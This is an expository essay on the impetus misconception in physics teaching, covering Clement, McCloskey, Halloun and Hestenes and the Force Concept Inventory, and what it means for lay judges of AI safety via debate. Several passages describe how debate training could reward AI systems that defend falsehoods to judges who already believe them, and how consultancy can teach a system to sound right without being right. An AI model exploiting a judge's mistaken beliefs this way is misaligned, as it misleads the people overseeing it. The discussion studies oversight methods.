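# Why mistaken intuitions about force and motion survive university physics, and what they mean for lay judges of AI debates

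## Force, motion and the judge in an AI debate

The impetus belief is that a moving object contains a force, which it got from whatever set it moving, and that this force keeps it going and then fades. This contradicts Newton's laws of motion and is among the best-known misconceptions in physics teaching. A misconception here means a wrong answer that many people give for similar reasons, whether or not a coherent theory lies behind it. Since the 1980s, physics teachers have tested university students for such beliefs before and after their courses. Lecture courses change the beliefs little on average, and courses built on discussion and immediate feedback change them more.

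The same belief is a problem for debate, a proposed way of supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that the judge can then correctly decide questions they could not have worked out alone. But a lay judge, someone untrained in the subject, often comes to a mechanics question with an answer already in mind, and that answer is often wrong. Mechanics is a convenient subject for studying this problem because nobody disputes the right answers to elementary questions, and teachers have decades of records of students' mistakes.

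### A puck on ice

Suppose a 0.17-kilogram puck lies at rest on an ice rink. A player pushes it with a stick for half a second, then it leaves the stick and slides across the rink. Only what happens after the puck leaves the stick matters here.

Four terms are enough to describe the motion of a hockey puck. Velocity is speed and direction, such as ten metres per second towards the far goal. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, so in physics a puck accelerates when it slows down or turns as well as when it speeds up. A force is a push or pull that one thing exerts on another, measured in newtons. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity.

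Newton's first law is that an object at rest stays at rest, and a moving object keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed, unless a net force acts on it ("net" because forces in opposite directions cancel). The second law gives the size of the effect:

F = m × a

where F is the net force, m the mass and a the acceleration. One can also write it as a statement about momentum: the net force equals the rate at which momentum changes. Either way, force goes with *change* in velocity. Velocity itself does not appear in the equation, and a puck can have any velocity at all while the net force on it is zero.

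A net force of 3.4 newtons gives this puck an acceleration of 3.4 / 0.17 = 20 metres per second squared. After half a second it is moving at 10 metres per second, and its momentum is 1.7 kilogram-metres per second. Then the stick loses contact, and the forward force drops to zero at once. Gravity still pulls the puck down and the ice pushes it up, but these forces cancel. Without friction or air resistance, the puck would keep moving at 10 metres per second until it reached the end of the ice.

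Real ice has some friction. If the friction is 0.17 newtons, pointing backwards, the puck slows by one metre per second every second and stops after ten seconds, having travelled 50 metres. Nothing pushes it forward at any point during those ten seconds.

### Where the impetus belief departs from Newton

If asked what forces act on the puck halfway across the rink, many people would include a forward force, which they would describe as the force of the push or the force the player gave it. They would say the puck moves because this force is still in it, and slows down because the force is running out.

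Under Newton's laws, a force is an interaction between two objects, so the stick's push on the puck ends when they lose contact, and the puck can't carry it away. The puck doesn't need a force to keep moving. If a steady forward force did act on a puck on frictionless ice, the puck would go faster and faster instead of gliding at a steady speed. Newton's laws attribute the puck's slowing to friction, whereas under the impetus belief it would slow down even with nothing to resist it, because the force inside it fades on its own.

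People who talk about the force in the puck may simply mean its momentum. The puck does carry momentum, a harder push gives it more, and in everyday speech the two words are close to interchangeable. But momentum is not a force (the two have different units), and it does not fade on its own. Without friction or air, the puck would keep its 1.7 kilogram-metres per second indefinitely. Asking people what the puck would do on such a rink therefore helps to show what they mean. Someone who expects it to slow down anyway does not mean momentum. Someone who expects it to keep going may still think that a force inside the puck keeps it moving, so it is useful to ask them which forces act on it. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of force and motion without calculation, has questions of this sort, with common misconceptions as the wrong options.

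The belief is easy to acquire because almost everything that people push around at home stops soon after they stop pushing. On a carpet, where friction is 0.85 newtons instead of 0.17, the same puck stops after two seconds and 10 metres, and a book slid across a table stops almost as soon as the push ends. A harder push sends either one farther. The idea of a force that goes in with the push and then drains away predicts all of this correctly using only one quantity, whereas a full Newtonian treatment needs the mass, the friction of the surface and the resistance of the air. People also feel their own push in the hand, but not the friction that acts on the book once it has left the hand.

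Pushing a shopping trolley seems to confirm that motion needs force, because you have to keep pushing to hold a steady speed. In the correct, Newtonian explanation, the push exactly balances friction, so the net force is zero and the velocity stays constant. But friction is easy to overlook, and overlooking it causes no problems in a supermarket. The intuitive and Newtonian accounts give different predictions mainly when friction is very small or when someone asks about the forces themselves, and most people rarely meet either situation outside a physics course.

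### Philoponus and Buridan

Scholars once carefully defended similar ideas. Aristotle held that whatever moves needs a mover in contact with it. He struggled to explain why a thrown stone keeps moving, and said that the air pushes it along. John Philoponus, a philosopher in sixth-century Alexandria, rejected this explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Philoponus*, he proposed that the thrower gives the stone a motive force, which runs out as the stone travels. He thought the air only hinders the stone's motion.

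John Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, gave the theory its best-known form. His argument, translated in *John Buridan and the Theory of Impetus*, begins with cases of motion that the air cannot explain. For example, a ship keeps moving after its haulers stop pulling it. If air were pushing the ship, the outer stalks of any straw on board should bend forwards, but they bend backwards. Buridan concluded that a mover gives the body it moves an "impetus", which is stronger the faster the body is moved and the more matter it contains.

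In Buridan's theory, however, impetus fades only because air resistance and the stone's weight wear it down. He tentatively suggested that God gave the heavenly spheres their impetus at the Creation and that they had kept it ever since because nothing resisted them. On a frictionless rink, a puck would presumably keep sliding under Buridan's theory, as it does under Newton's, although Buridan would have said that a force in the puck was moving it. The modern misconception, in which the force runs out by itself, is closer to the theory of Philoponus, from late antiquity, than to the medieval theory whose name it shares.

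Researchers disagree about what the likeness between students' errors and pre-Newtonian physics shows. The entry on intuitive physics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the comparison to work from around 1980 by Michael McCloskey and Alfonso Caramazza, who argued that people hold a real, though pre-Newtonian, theory of motion. Other researchers think that people run something like a rough mental simulation, or apply rules of thumb that work in familiar cases, and the entry reports no strong consensus. It also reports that the errors largely disappear when people watch realistic moving scenes instead of looking at sketches. A student who draws a forward arrow on a sliding puck may be working from a theory like that of Philoponus or making up an answer on the spot, and would draw the same arrow either way. The difference might matter a good deal for a judge's verdict, because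 an improvised answer should be easier to give up than a theory.

### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game between two AI systems. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins. The systems may give the same answer, though experimenters usually assign them opposite ones. Each debater attacks the weakest point in what the other has just said, so the dispute narrows step by step without covering every relevant argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the intuition that what remains at the end is simple enough for a human to judge directly.

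Debate is meant for situations where people will want to check the answers of AI systems that know more than they do, so the judge may know much less than the debaters. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, depending on how judges decide. If the debater with the true answer wins 60 debates in 100, training should produce more honesty. If that debater wins only 40, the same training rewards the false answer and will produce systems that are good at defending falsehoods to people who are inclined to believe them. Judges can make some mistakes, but they have to favour true answers more often than false ones on the kind of question being debated.

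*AI safety via debate* includes an example of a dispute about a long physical process, in which the debaters keep halving the stretch of time they disagree about. Suppose one debater claims that a puck on perfectly frictionless ice, with no air, is still moving at 10 metres per second after a minute, and the other claims that it has stopped. Asked about the halfway point, the second debater says that the puck had slowed to 5 metres per second by then. After a few more rounds they are down to a single second, in which the puck supposedly lost a sixth of a metre per second while nothing pushed it backwards. The judge now only has to decide whether that one step is possible, rather than follow a whole minute of motion. A judge who knows Newton's first law sees that it is not. A judge who holds the impetus belief finds it ordinary, since moving things do slow down, so the debate has narrowed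 the dispute as designed, but to the one point on which this judge is mistaken.

Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument will help once a debater has opened with a falsehood that the judge already believes. They point to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion instead of by its logic. Their possible remedies include training judges, picking out the better ones, and taking a majority vote of several. Voting can cancel random errors, but it is a doubtful remedy for a misconception that most of the judges share. If three judges err independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

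To test whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Consultancy was introduced after the 2018 proposal, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). It was meant as a worst case of the common practice of training AI systems on human ratings, where a system may learn to sound right without being right. In that study, judges answered questions about short stories that the debaters and consultants had read and the judges had not. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could question the consultant. When people served as debaters and consultants, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. When the language model GPT-4 took those roles, Michael and colleagues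 found no difference between the two methods.

The 84 per cent is encouraging, but these judges had almost nothing to unlearn. The stories were fiction, so a judge could hardly have an opinion about them in advance. In 91 per cent of the debates, the judge's prior belief (how likely the judge thought each answer was before hearing any argument) lay between 45 and 55 per cent for either answer. Someone who has pushed trolleys for thirty years already leans towards one answer to a question about force and motion. Physics puzzles, which researchers at OpenAI had already used for debates between people in 2019, are a harder test in this respect than unfamiliar stories.

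A semester of lectures can leave the impetus belief in place, and a debate is much shorter. The sessions that Michael and colleagues ran averaged about 1,000 words, which takes a few minutes to read. But a debate has an easier task in one way, because the judge has to get only one question right, even if they otherwise keep the belief. The judge also sees an objection to the wrong answer, which a lecturer working through standard problems may never raise. Unlike a lecturer, though, the debater arguing for the right answer faces a skilled opponent who defends the misconception.

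## The tossed coin and the curved tube

Much of the evidence for the impetus belief goes back to a handful of pencil-and-paper questions that American psychologists and physics teachers gave students around 1980. Each question takes a minute or two and needs no calculation. Many students got them wrong, including students who had taken physics. Researchers have since repeated the questions with other groups, redrawn the pictures and swapped the objects in them, and the share of wrong answers has varied surprisingly widely.

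### A coin on its way up

In a study published in 1982, John Clement asked first-year university students on a pre-engineering course about a coin tossed straight up. He asked them to draw an arrow for each force acting on the coin after it had left the hand and was halfway to its highest point.

If air resistance is small enough to ignore, the correct drawing has one arrow, pointing down. Suppose the coin has a mass of five grams and leaves the hand at 3 metres per second. The hand pushes it upwards only while the two are touching. After that, gravity is the only force on the coin, about 0.05 newtons, and it takes 9.8 metres per second off the coin's upward speed every second. Halfway up, the coin is still rising at about 2.1 metres per second. After three tenths of a second it reaches the top, 46 centimetres above the hand, and for an instant its speed is zero. The force on it there is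 the same 0.05 newtons, which is why it comes down again.

The common wrong drawing has a second arrow, pointing up. According to *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016), students thought that the force of the hand had to be greater than gravity while the coin was rising, and that it gradually died away. They thought the net force was zero at the top and that gravity was greater on the way down. This account breaks Newton's second law twice, though it sounds like physics. If the upward force were still greater than gravity after the toss, the coin would speed up as it rose. And if the forces balanced at the top, the coin, momentarily at rest, would stay there.

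Clement tested students before and after a mechanics course. Afterwards, 75 per cent still drew the upward arrow, according to *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think* (Robertson, Goodhew and Heron, 2022). In interviews, students called the force it represented "the force of the throw" or the "upward original force". Clement called it "rather disturbing" that the idea persisted after a mechanics course.

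The question's wording may have raised the figure. Donley and Ashcraft (1992) point out in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* that the instructions were to draw "one or more arrows" and to make them longer for larger forces, when the right answer was a single arrow. A student who had drawn only gravity could easily have concluded that something was missing. Still, nothing in the wording suggested that the missing force pointed up or came from the throw. Students also reason this way about elevators. Many believe that the cable must pull harder than gravity because the elevator is moving up, although at a steady speed the two forces are equal.

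### A ball out of a curved tube

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) showed 47 undergraduates at Johns Hopkins University overhead drawings of curved tubes lying flat on a table. The students drew the path a ball would take after entering one end of the tube at speed and leaving the other. Thirty-two of them had taken a physics course at school or university.

Inside the tube, the wall turns the ball by continually pushing it towards the inside of the bend. That push stops when the ball leaves the tube. Gravity and the support of the table still act on the ball, but they are vertical and cancel. With no net force on it, the ball continues in a straight line in the direction it was moving when it left, however many turns the tube has.

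According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33 per cent of the students drew the ball curving after it left a C-shaped tube, and 51 per cent did so for a spiral tube. In a similar question about a ball whirled on a string, 30 per cent thought the ball would keep curving after it came free. Some of the students said in interviews that the tube or string gave the ball a curving "momentum", which would eventually wear off. McCloskey and his colleagues called this a belief in curvilinear impetus. It goes further than the belief about the coin, because the force inside the ball is supposed to make it curve as well as keep it moving.

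Extra turns in the tube change people's answers, even though they don't affect the ball's path after it leaves. *Investigations about Science Misconceptions* (2010) reports the same pattern in a later survey, where a tube with three half-turns drew more impetus answers than a tube with one. Someone who believes in curvilinear impetus could say that a longer spiral gives the ball a stronger tendency to curve. But a spiral is also a more striking picture, and a person with no theory might just continue the curve they see.

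### A bomb from an aeroplane

An aeroplane flies level at a constant speed and releases a bomb. Many people predict that the bomb will fall straight down from the point of release. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) called this the straight-down belief. *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly* (Cooke and Breedin, 1994) reports that 36 per cent of participants in McCloskey's 1983 work held it.

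Suppose the aeroplane is flying at 100 metres per second, 500 metres up. Until its release, the bomb is also moving forward at 100 metres per second. If air resistance is negligible, no horizontal force acts on the bomb afterwards, so it keeps that forward speed all the way down, while gravity makes it fall faster and faster. After one second it has moved 100 metres forward and about 5 metres down, and after two seconds 200 metres forward and about 20 metres down. These points lie on a curve called a parabola. The bomb lands after about ten seconds, roughly a kilometre beyond the point of release and directly below the aeroplane. In real air it would fall somewhat behind the aeroplane, but it would still travel a long way forward.

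McCloskey thought people believe that an object picks up impetus when it is thrown or rolled, but not when it is merely carried. A bomb hanging under a wing would then have no forward force to keep it going after its release. He and his colleagues also thought that a perceptual illusion contributed to the error. Seen from the aeroplane, the bomb drops straight down because the two move forward together, and people who watch an object fall from a moving vehicle may judge its path against the vehicle rather than the ground. Children make the same error when they see a real ball drop from a moving toy train, so it can't come only from bad diagrams.

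### What a conventional course changed

By the early 1990s, physics teachers commonly believed that ordinary university courses did little to correct these errors. Donley and Ashcraft, two psychologists at Cleveland State University, thought most of the evidence for this was weak. Some researchers had tested students only once, after a course, and in effect compared them with a perfect score. Others had compared people who had taken more physics with people who had taken less, but the two groups might have differed before they studied any physics.

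Donley and Ashcraft tested students from two conventional courses, a basic one without calculus and an advanced one for future physicists and engineers. Different students from the same courses took the test before and after the relevant lectures, so nobody could improve by remembering the questions. The students drew paths for the spiral tube, a softball whirling on a string that comes loose, the bomb, a ball rolling off a cliff, and a pendulum whose string breaks as the ball passes the lowest point. The table gives the percentage of correct drawings.

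| Problem | Basic course, before (37 students) | Basic course, after (51) | Advanced course, before (26) | Advanced course, after (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral tube | 54.0 | 84.5 | 55.0 | 74.0 |
| Softball on a string | 39.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Bomb from an aeroplane | 14.5 | 27.5 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Ball off a cliff | 64.5 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| Broken pendulum | 11.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 62.0 |

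Students on the basic course made statistically significant gains on the tube and softball problems. The share who drew a curved path out of the tube fell from 24 to 6 per cent. Students on the advanced course improved significantly only on the pendulum problem, though by a great deal. Answers to the bomb problem hardly changed on either course. Among the basic students, 43 per cent drew the bomb falling straight down before the lectures and 36 per cent did so afterwards. Another error, drawing its path as a straight diagonal line forwards and down, was about as common after the lectures as before.

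Donley and Ashcraft suggest that the curved-path errors are easier to correct because a student needs only one rule, that a body with no force on it goes straight. The student has to combine a steady forward motion with an accelerating fall to solve the bomb problem. In a second study, they gave students from the same courses a multiple-choice test. The basic students' overall score did not improve significantly, but their score on the curved-path questions did, from under a third to 57 per cent. An overall score can therefore hide a real change on one kind of question.

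The groups are small, and the advanced students who took the test "before" came from the following year's class, so the individual percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. But the selection problem that Donley and Ashcraft warned about appears in their data, since the advanced students were well ahead of the basic students on the bomb problem before the lectures began. Learning in other fields doesn't seem to help much either. Of eight psychology professors who took the test, two got the bomb problem right.

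### Fewer arrows in newer samples

Robertson and colleagues gave slightly modified versions of the original questions to students on introductory physics courses at six American universities. They gave the coin question to 644 students, the curved tubes to 214 and a pendulum question to 429. All the students had already been taught about forces and motion. The researchers defined impetus-like drawings broadly, counting any upward arrow on the coin and any curved path out of a tube.

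In the pendulum question, students draw the forces on a ball as it swings on a string through its lowest point, whereas students in the Cleveland study were asked for a path. The string pulls the ball up and gravity pulls it down. The string pulls a little harder because the ball's path is bending upwards, but neither force points sideways. A sideways arrow in the direction of motion suggests that the student thinks something must be pushing the ball along.

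In 1990 Sadanand and Kess reported such arrows from 63 per cent of a group of school seniors. Robertson and colleagues found sideways arrows in only 14.5 per cent of drawings, even counting arrows in either direction. The rate was 4.5 per cent at one university, 20.5 per cent in a course at another and 36.8 per cent in a course at a third. Impetus-like drawings for the coin and the tubes were also less common than in the original studies, and the rate again depended on which students answered.

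It isn't clear why. Robertson and colleagues consider it possible, though unlikely, that the belief was never as common as the early papers made it seem. Fewer students may now start the course with it, or the teaching may have worked, since all the courses drew on research into how students learn physics, which most courses in 1980 did not. The study can't distinguish between these last two explanations because it didn't test students before they were taught. The students were also probably wealthier than average, and comparing them with school seniors from 1990 is somewhat unfair. So the study is good evidence against the claim that most students keep the belief regardless of teaching. It is much weaker evidence about people who have never taken physics, because every student in it had just studied forces.

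In the new samples, about three quarters of the students who drew an impetus-like arrow labelled it in a way that fitted the impetus reading. This suggests that the early researchers were mostly right to interpret such arrows as impetus rather than velocity, even if students draw them less often today.

### Water, bullets and moving pictures

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, stopped 80 students in a hallway at the University of Michigan and showed them a real tube of clear plastic, wound through one and a half turns and mounted on a flat board. They asked each student to draw the path of a steel ball coming out of the tube, and the path of water if someone connected a hose to the far end. Of the 80 students, 31 drew a straight path for the ball and 53 drew one for the water. The same law of motion applies to both,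 but most people have seen water come out of a coiled garden hose without spiraling.

Solving the water problem first didn't clearly help students with the ball problem. Among students who got the water problem right, 15 of the 26 who did it first also got the ball problem right, compared with 10 of the 27 who did the ball problem first. The difference is in the expected direction and isn't tiny, but with so few students it could be chance. A second experiment, with 81 women, added another familiar problem, about a rifle with a curved barrel. Students who started with the two familiar problems did no better on the ball problem than those who started with the ball problem.

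Kaiser and colleagues asked students why the ball should behave differently. Some said that liquids and solids move differently. Others thought a bullet would be going too fast to pick up the curve of the barrel. One student, who had taken two years of physics at school and got As, said that bullets always go straight, and that water seems to go straight however twisted the hose is. She still imagined the ball following the tube around.

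Showing people realistic motion can also help. Cooke and Breedin describe an earlier experiment in which people picked out the correct path more often from videotapes of moving objects than from still pictures. But when they added animation to their own problems, it had no significant effect on the paths people chose or drew. They attribute this to the animation, in which objects did not speed up and slow down as real ones do.

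Handling real objects does not get rid of the errors either. In a 1983 experiment by McCloskey and Kohl, people had to push a puck through a curved tube, and 25 per cent moved it in a way that suggested they expected it to keep curving. In the drawing task, 51 per cent drew a curved path out of the spiral, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Cooke and Breedin were mainly interested in a simpler change, having people choose the path instead of drawing it. Their 60 participants were students at Rice University and employees of NASA's Johnson Space Center and one of its contractors. Everyone answered twelve problems about balls leaving tubes, cliffs and pendulums, and about a rocket that drifts through space and then fires its engine at right angles to its drift. Half drew the path, and the other half picked it from four pictures, three of which showed common errors.

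People who had taken a college physics course did equally well whether they drew the path or chose it from pictures. Those who hadn't drew the correct path 41 per cent of the time and chose it 61 per cent of the time. On the pendulum problem, they drew it correctly 24 per cent of the time and chose correctly 67 per cent of the time. A second experiment had 148 participants and offered only two pictures to choose from, the correct path and the classic misconception. In that experiment, people with little physics drew the correct path 58 per cent of the time and chose it 75 per cent of the time.

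Guessing could account for a good part of this. If 42 per cent of drawings are wrong, and everyone who would have drawn wrongly guesses between two pictures instead, the score rises to 79 per cent, which is higher than Cooke and Breedin found. But a person who firmly believes that the bomb falls straight down shouldn't need to guess, because one of the pictures shows that path. And on the standard version of the rocket problem, 25 per cent of answers were correct for drawing and 72 per cent for choosing. That gap is too large for guessing to explain, so at least some people who would draw the wrong path can recognise the right one.

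### A theory, or something looser

McCloskey attributes all these errors to the impetus belief, which he considers a real theory that people apply to one problem after another. He had 13 people think aloud while solving motion problems, interviewed them at length and concluded that 11 of them held the theory. Under this single theory, the coin needs an upward force because it is going up, the ball has picked up a curving force from the tube, and the bomb has picked up no force because the aeroplane only carried it.

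It also makes sense of a result from Cleveland. Before the basic course, 64.5 per cent of students solved the problem of the ball rolling off a cliff correctly, but only 14.5 per cent solved the bomb problem correctly. To a physicist, the two problems are the same, since each object starts with a horizontal forward velocity and then falls. But if people think that a rolling ball has impetus and a carried bomb has none, they should do much worse on the bomb.

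Differences between age groups also seem to fit the idea that people build up a theory of motion over time. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube task to college students and to children between 4 and 12. The preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and the school-aged children did worse than both. A simple tendency to continue the tube's curve would not easily explain why a nine-year-old does worse than a four-year-old.

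Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks that students' ideas are not organised enough to be a theory. In a passage that Cooke and Breedin quote, he calls them "a fragmented collection of ideas, loosely connected and reinforcing". One such idea might be that effects fade with time, as the sound of a bell does. Another might be that a moving thing needs something to move it. Each makes sense in some situations, and which one comes to mind depends on the problem. In the survey reported in *Investigations about Science Misconceptions*, about a tenth of the people who answered a rocket question drew a straight stretch before the curve, as though the engine took a while to have any effect. diSessa has discussed this delay as a separate idea, "warming up", which the impetus theory does not obviously include.

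Cooke and Breedin largely agree with diSessa. They think people treat each question as a new problem and build an answer on the spot from the drawing, the wording, any answer options and whatever they happen to remember, such as a garden hose, some Newtonian physics or an idea about impetus. diSessa's claim is mainly about what knowledge people have, while theirs is about how people use it, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two claims.

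Their best evidence comes from people's written reasons. They counted a person as holding a naive theory only if the person gave the same kind of wrong explanation for all three versions of at least two problems. By this standard, three of the 60 people in the first experiment held an impetus theory, and none of the 148 in the second did. Applied to correct explanations, the standard identified 11 consistent Newtonians in the first experiment and 30 in the second. Only about 15 per cent of the wrong explanations involved anything like impetus, and roughly half of those accompanied a correct path, so many people evidently draw the right path for the wrong reason, or at least for no reason they can state.

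McCloskey has two reasonable replies. Nearly half of all the explanations were vague or incomplete, and a vague answer isn't evidence that its writer lacks a theory. Also, when Cooke and Breedin gave the people in their second experiment true-or-false questions, all but three gave at least one answer consistent with impetus theory. Two thirds of those with good physics training gave three or more such answers out of seven, although many of them complained that the statements were ambiguous. Long interviews like McCloskey's get past vague answers, but they also give the interviewer more chances to lead the person towards a theory, which worries Donley and Ashcraft.

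The other reply is that a test of consistency has to use the believer's own categories. Someone who treats the cliff and the bomb differently is inconsistent under Newton's theory, but may be consistently applying a rule about carried objects. This is a good defence for the bomb but not for the rocket, which is moving without being carried before it fires its engine sideways, much as the ball is rolling before it reaches the edge of the cliff. The cliff and rocket problems match in McCloskey's theory as well as in Newton's, yet in the first experiment people got the cliff right 72 per cent of the time and the rocket 31 per cent.

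In their study of the hose, Kaiser and colleagues suggested as a compromise that people first look for a familiar case and, if they can't find one, fall back on general principles, which are often wrong. This would explain why impetus errors cluster in strange problems such as the spiral tube. *Are Conceptions Of Motion Based On A Naive Theory Or On Prototypes?* reports interviews that broadly fit this account. People solving motion problems felt that they were acting the scene out in their minds rather than deducing an answer from a theory.

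On the whole, the evidence favours the looser accounts. People with a well-formed theory should not abandon it when water replaces the ball, or when they are shown the right path as one of two options. But the pieces of intuition are not random. The impetus belief recurs across decades and with different objects, and a minority of people acted on it by pushing a real puck as if it would curve, rather than only giving it as a written answer.

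Researchers also disagree about whether "misconception" is the right word for it. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021), in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, read the answers of 577 students at three universities to the question about forces on a swinging ball. They arranged the answers along a line. At one end were students who drew a sideways "force of movement" that kept the ball going. Next came students who said a force had started the ball moving but was no longer acting, and others who said the ball was still moving because of its earlier momentum. Students in these last two groups mostly drew only the two correct forces. They agreed with the first group that something has to account for the motion, but thought, as Newton did, that it need not be a force acting now.

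A teacher could use this account to show a student who talks about the force of the throw that the throw does matter, but that what the coin keeps afterwards is momentum. However, Robertson and colleagues present a theoretical argument, and they did not track any student making this change. Their account is also compatible with diSessa's, and several of their references are to work by him and his allies. They differ from him mainly on what to do with the pieces of knowledge he describes.

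If people do improvise their answers, they still don't regard them as guesses. Cooke and Breedin asked for a confidence rating after every problem, on a scale where 3 meant moderately confident and 4 very confident. In the first experiment, people without physics training averaged 3.3 while getting about half the paths right. They were exactly as confident when they drew the path as when they chose it from four pictures, although their drawings were wrong much more often than their choices.

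## The Arizona State tests and the Force Concept Inventory

The coin, tube and bomb questions each test one or two ideas, and the answers depend a good deal on the drawing. To measure how much a whole course changes students' beliefs, a teacher needs many such questions, in a form that a large class can answer within an hour. Halloun and Hestenes (1985), two physicists at Arizona State University, presented such a test in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* and used it to compare lecture courses. Hestenes and two schoolteachers later turned it into the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which is still the most popular test of its kind in physics teaching.

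### A test built from students' mistakes

Halloun and Hestenes tried out versions of their test on more than 1,000 college students over three years. In the early versions, students wrote their answers in their own words. The two physicists then used the answers that reflected the most common misconceptions as the wrong options in a 36-question multiple-choice test. These options make it much harder to find the right answer by elimination, because a student with the impetus belief will usually see it among them. Wrong options that an examiner invents are likely to include some that nobody believes, which students can rule out.

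Several checks suggested that the questions were clear. Eleven graduate students all agreed on the right answers. Interviews with 22 introductory students showed that they understood the questions and the options. Halloun and Hestenes also checked the answers of 31 students with A grades for mistakes that the wording might have caused, and found none.

Students who take the same test twice may do better the second time because they remember it. To check for this, Halloun and Hestenes looked at 29 students who had not taken the pretest. Their post-test average was nearly identical to that of classmates who had, so seeing the questions in advance did not seem to help. Another 15 students took the post-test shortly after the middle of the semester and again at the end. Their average rose only from 22.8 to 23.6 out of 36, which suggests that students make most of their progress in the first half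 of the course. These groups are small, and students who miss a pretest may differ from the rest of the class in other ways, but a large memory effect would probably have shown up.

### Four lecturers with the same result

The main comparison involved four classes in the university's calculus-based physics course, where about 80 per cent of students were future engineers. Each week students attended three or four hours of lectures by a professor, in classes of between 80 and 230, and spent an hour in a smaller recitation class solving problems with a graduate teaching assistant.

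The four professors taught in very different ways. One was a theorist who stressed definitions and logical argument. Another spent a lot of time preparing demonstrations, tried hard to build students' physical intuition, and had twice won awards for outstanding teaching. A third solved one problem after another at the board. The fourth was teaching introductory physics for the first time and followed the textbook closely.

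All four classes made the same raw gain, about 14 per cent of the maximum score, or five more right answers out of 36. Halloun and Hestenes concluded that the gain from conventional teaching hardly depends on the professor. Students who earned A grades, about a tenth of those who finished the course, averaged only about 75 per cent on the post-test. Course grades depended almost entirely on exams made up mainly of physics problems, so a student could earn an A and still miss a quarter of these elementary questions.

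This is better evidence than most of what Donley and Ashcraft later criticised, because Halloun and Hestenes tested classes before and after teaching and checked whether taking the pretest had helped students. But all four professors worked at one university, covered the same chapters, and used the same textbook and the same kind of recitation. The comparison shows that a lecturer's style made little difference within that format, but not what a different format might do.

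Pretest and post-test scores correlated at between 0.60 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that a student's first score perfectly predicted the second. Halloun and Hestenes took this as another sign that students had changed little. It is a weaker sign than the small gain, because equal improvement by every student doesn't lower a correlation. If every student had gained 15 marks, the correlation would have been exactly 1. The correlations do show that students who started ahead tended to finish ahead.

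The pretest also predicted exam results, with a correlation of about 0.56 in each of three classes. The pretest and a separate mathematics test together accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in course performance, while all of the students' previous science and mathematics courses accounted for about 15 per cent. Students repeating the course after dropping out did no better than those taking it for the first time. Halloun and Hestenes saw the pretest's predictive power as evidence against the teaching, because students' original beliefs should matter less to the final result if a course replaces them with better ones.

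At a nearby high school, 80 students starting physics averaged only a little above 7.3, the score expected from guessing. Honours students, chosen for their academic records or test scores, had no better intuitions than the others. A score near chance can also come from a shared misconception, because if most of a class picks the same attractive wrong option, fewer than a fifth of the students may be left to pick the right one. Halloun and Hestenes thought low scores meant that misconceptions were "firmly in place", but the students they interviewed were in college. Whether low scorers are guessing or hold misconceptions matters for an AI debate, because a judge who is only guessing does not start out favouring either debater.

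### Sorting the beliefs

A companion paper, *Common sense concepts about motion* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985), analysed the wrong answers of 478 students from the calculus-based course. Before instruction, 65 per cent gave mainly answers that fitted the impetus theory, 18 per cent mainly Aristotelian answers and 17 per cent mainly Newtonian answers, but nearly every student mixed ideas from more than one theory. The table gives the percentage of students who showed each belief at least once and the percentage who held it consistently across similar questions.

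| Belief | At least once, before | At least once, after | Consistently, before | Consistently, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object with no net force on it slows down | 47 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| A constant force produces a constant speed | 66 | 54 | 2 | 1 |
| A moving object needs an impetus to keep it moving | 65 | 44 | 40 | 24 |
| An object's path depends on the impetus given to it | 37 | 15 | 3 | 1 |

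The belief that motion needs an impetus stands out because many students held it consistently. Cooke and Breedin found far fewer consistent impetus theorists, probably in part because they judged people by their own explanations, whereas students taking the Arizona test only had to recognise an impetus answer among the options. Despite the consistency of the impetus belief, Halloun and Hestenes described students' ideas as "bundles of loosely related and sometimes inconsistent concepts", which is close to diSessa's view. For example, 66 per cent of students chose the right curved path for a projectile, but only a fifth of them chose the similar path for a rocket firing its engine sideways.

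The lecture course evidently changed some answers, as the share of students who showed the impetus belief at least once fell by 21 percentage points, or nearly a third, to 44 per cent. Hestenes and colleagues later wrote that teaching that ignores students' beliefs is "almost totally ineffective" for most students, a stronger claim than these figures support. Still, 44 per cent is a lot for a belief that contradicts Newton's first law, and some of the other students may have learned which answers to avoid without understanding why.

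Halloun and Hestenes then drew up a taxonomy of these beliefs, sorted by the part of Newton's theory they replace. Students replace the first law with the belief that an object with no force on it stays at rest, and the second with the belief that every motion has a cause, either a continuing push or an impetus inside the object. Newton's third law is that two objects always push on each other equally hard, but students tend to think that the heavier or more active one pushes harder. Other entries concern particular influences on motion. For instance, many students think that a table holding up a ball exerts no force and simply gets in the way, or that gravity is just a tendency to fall.

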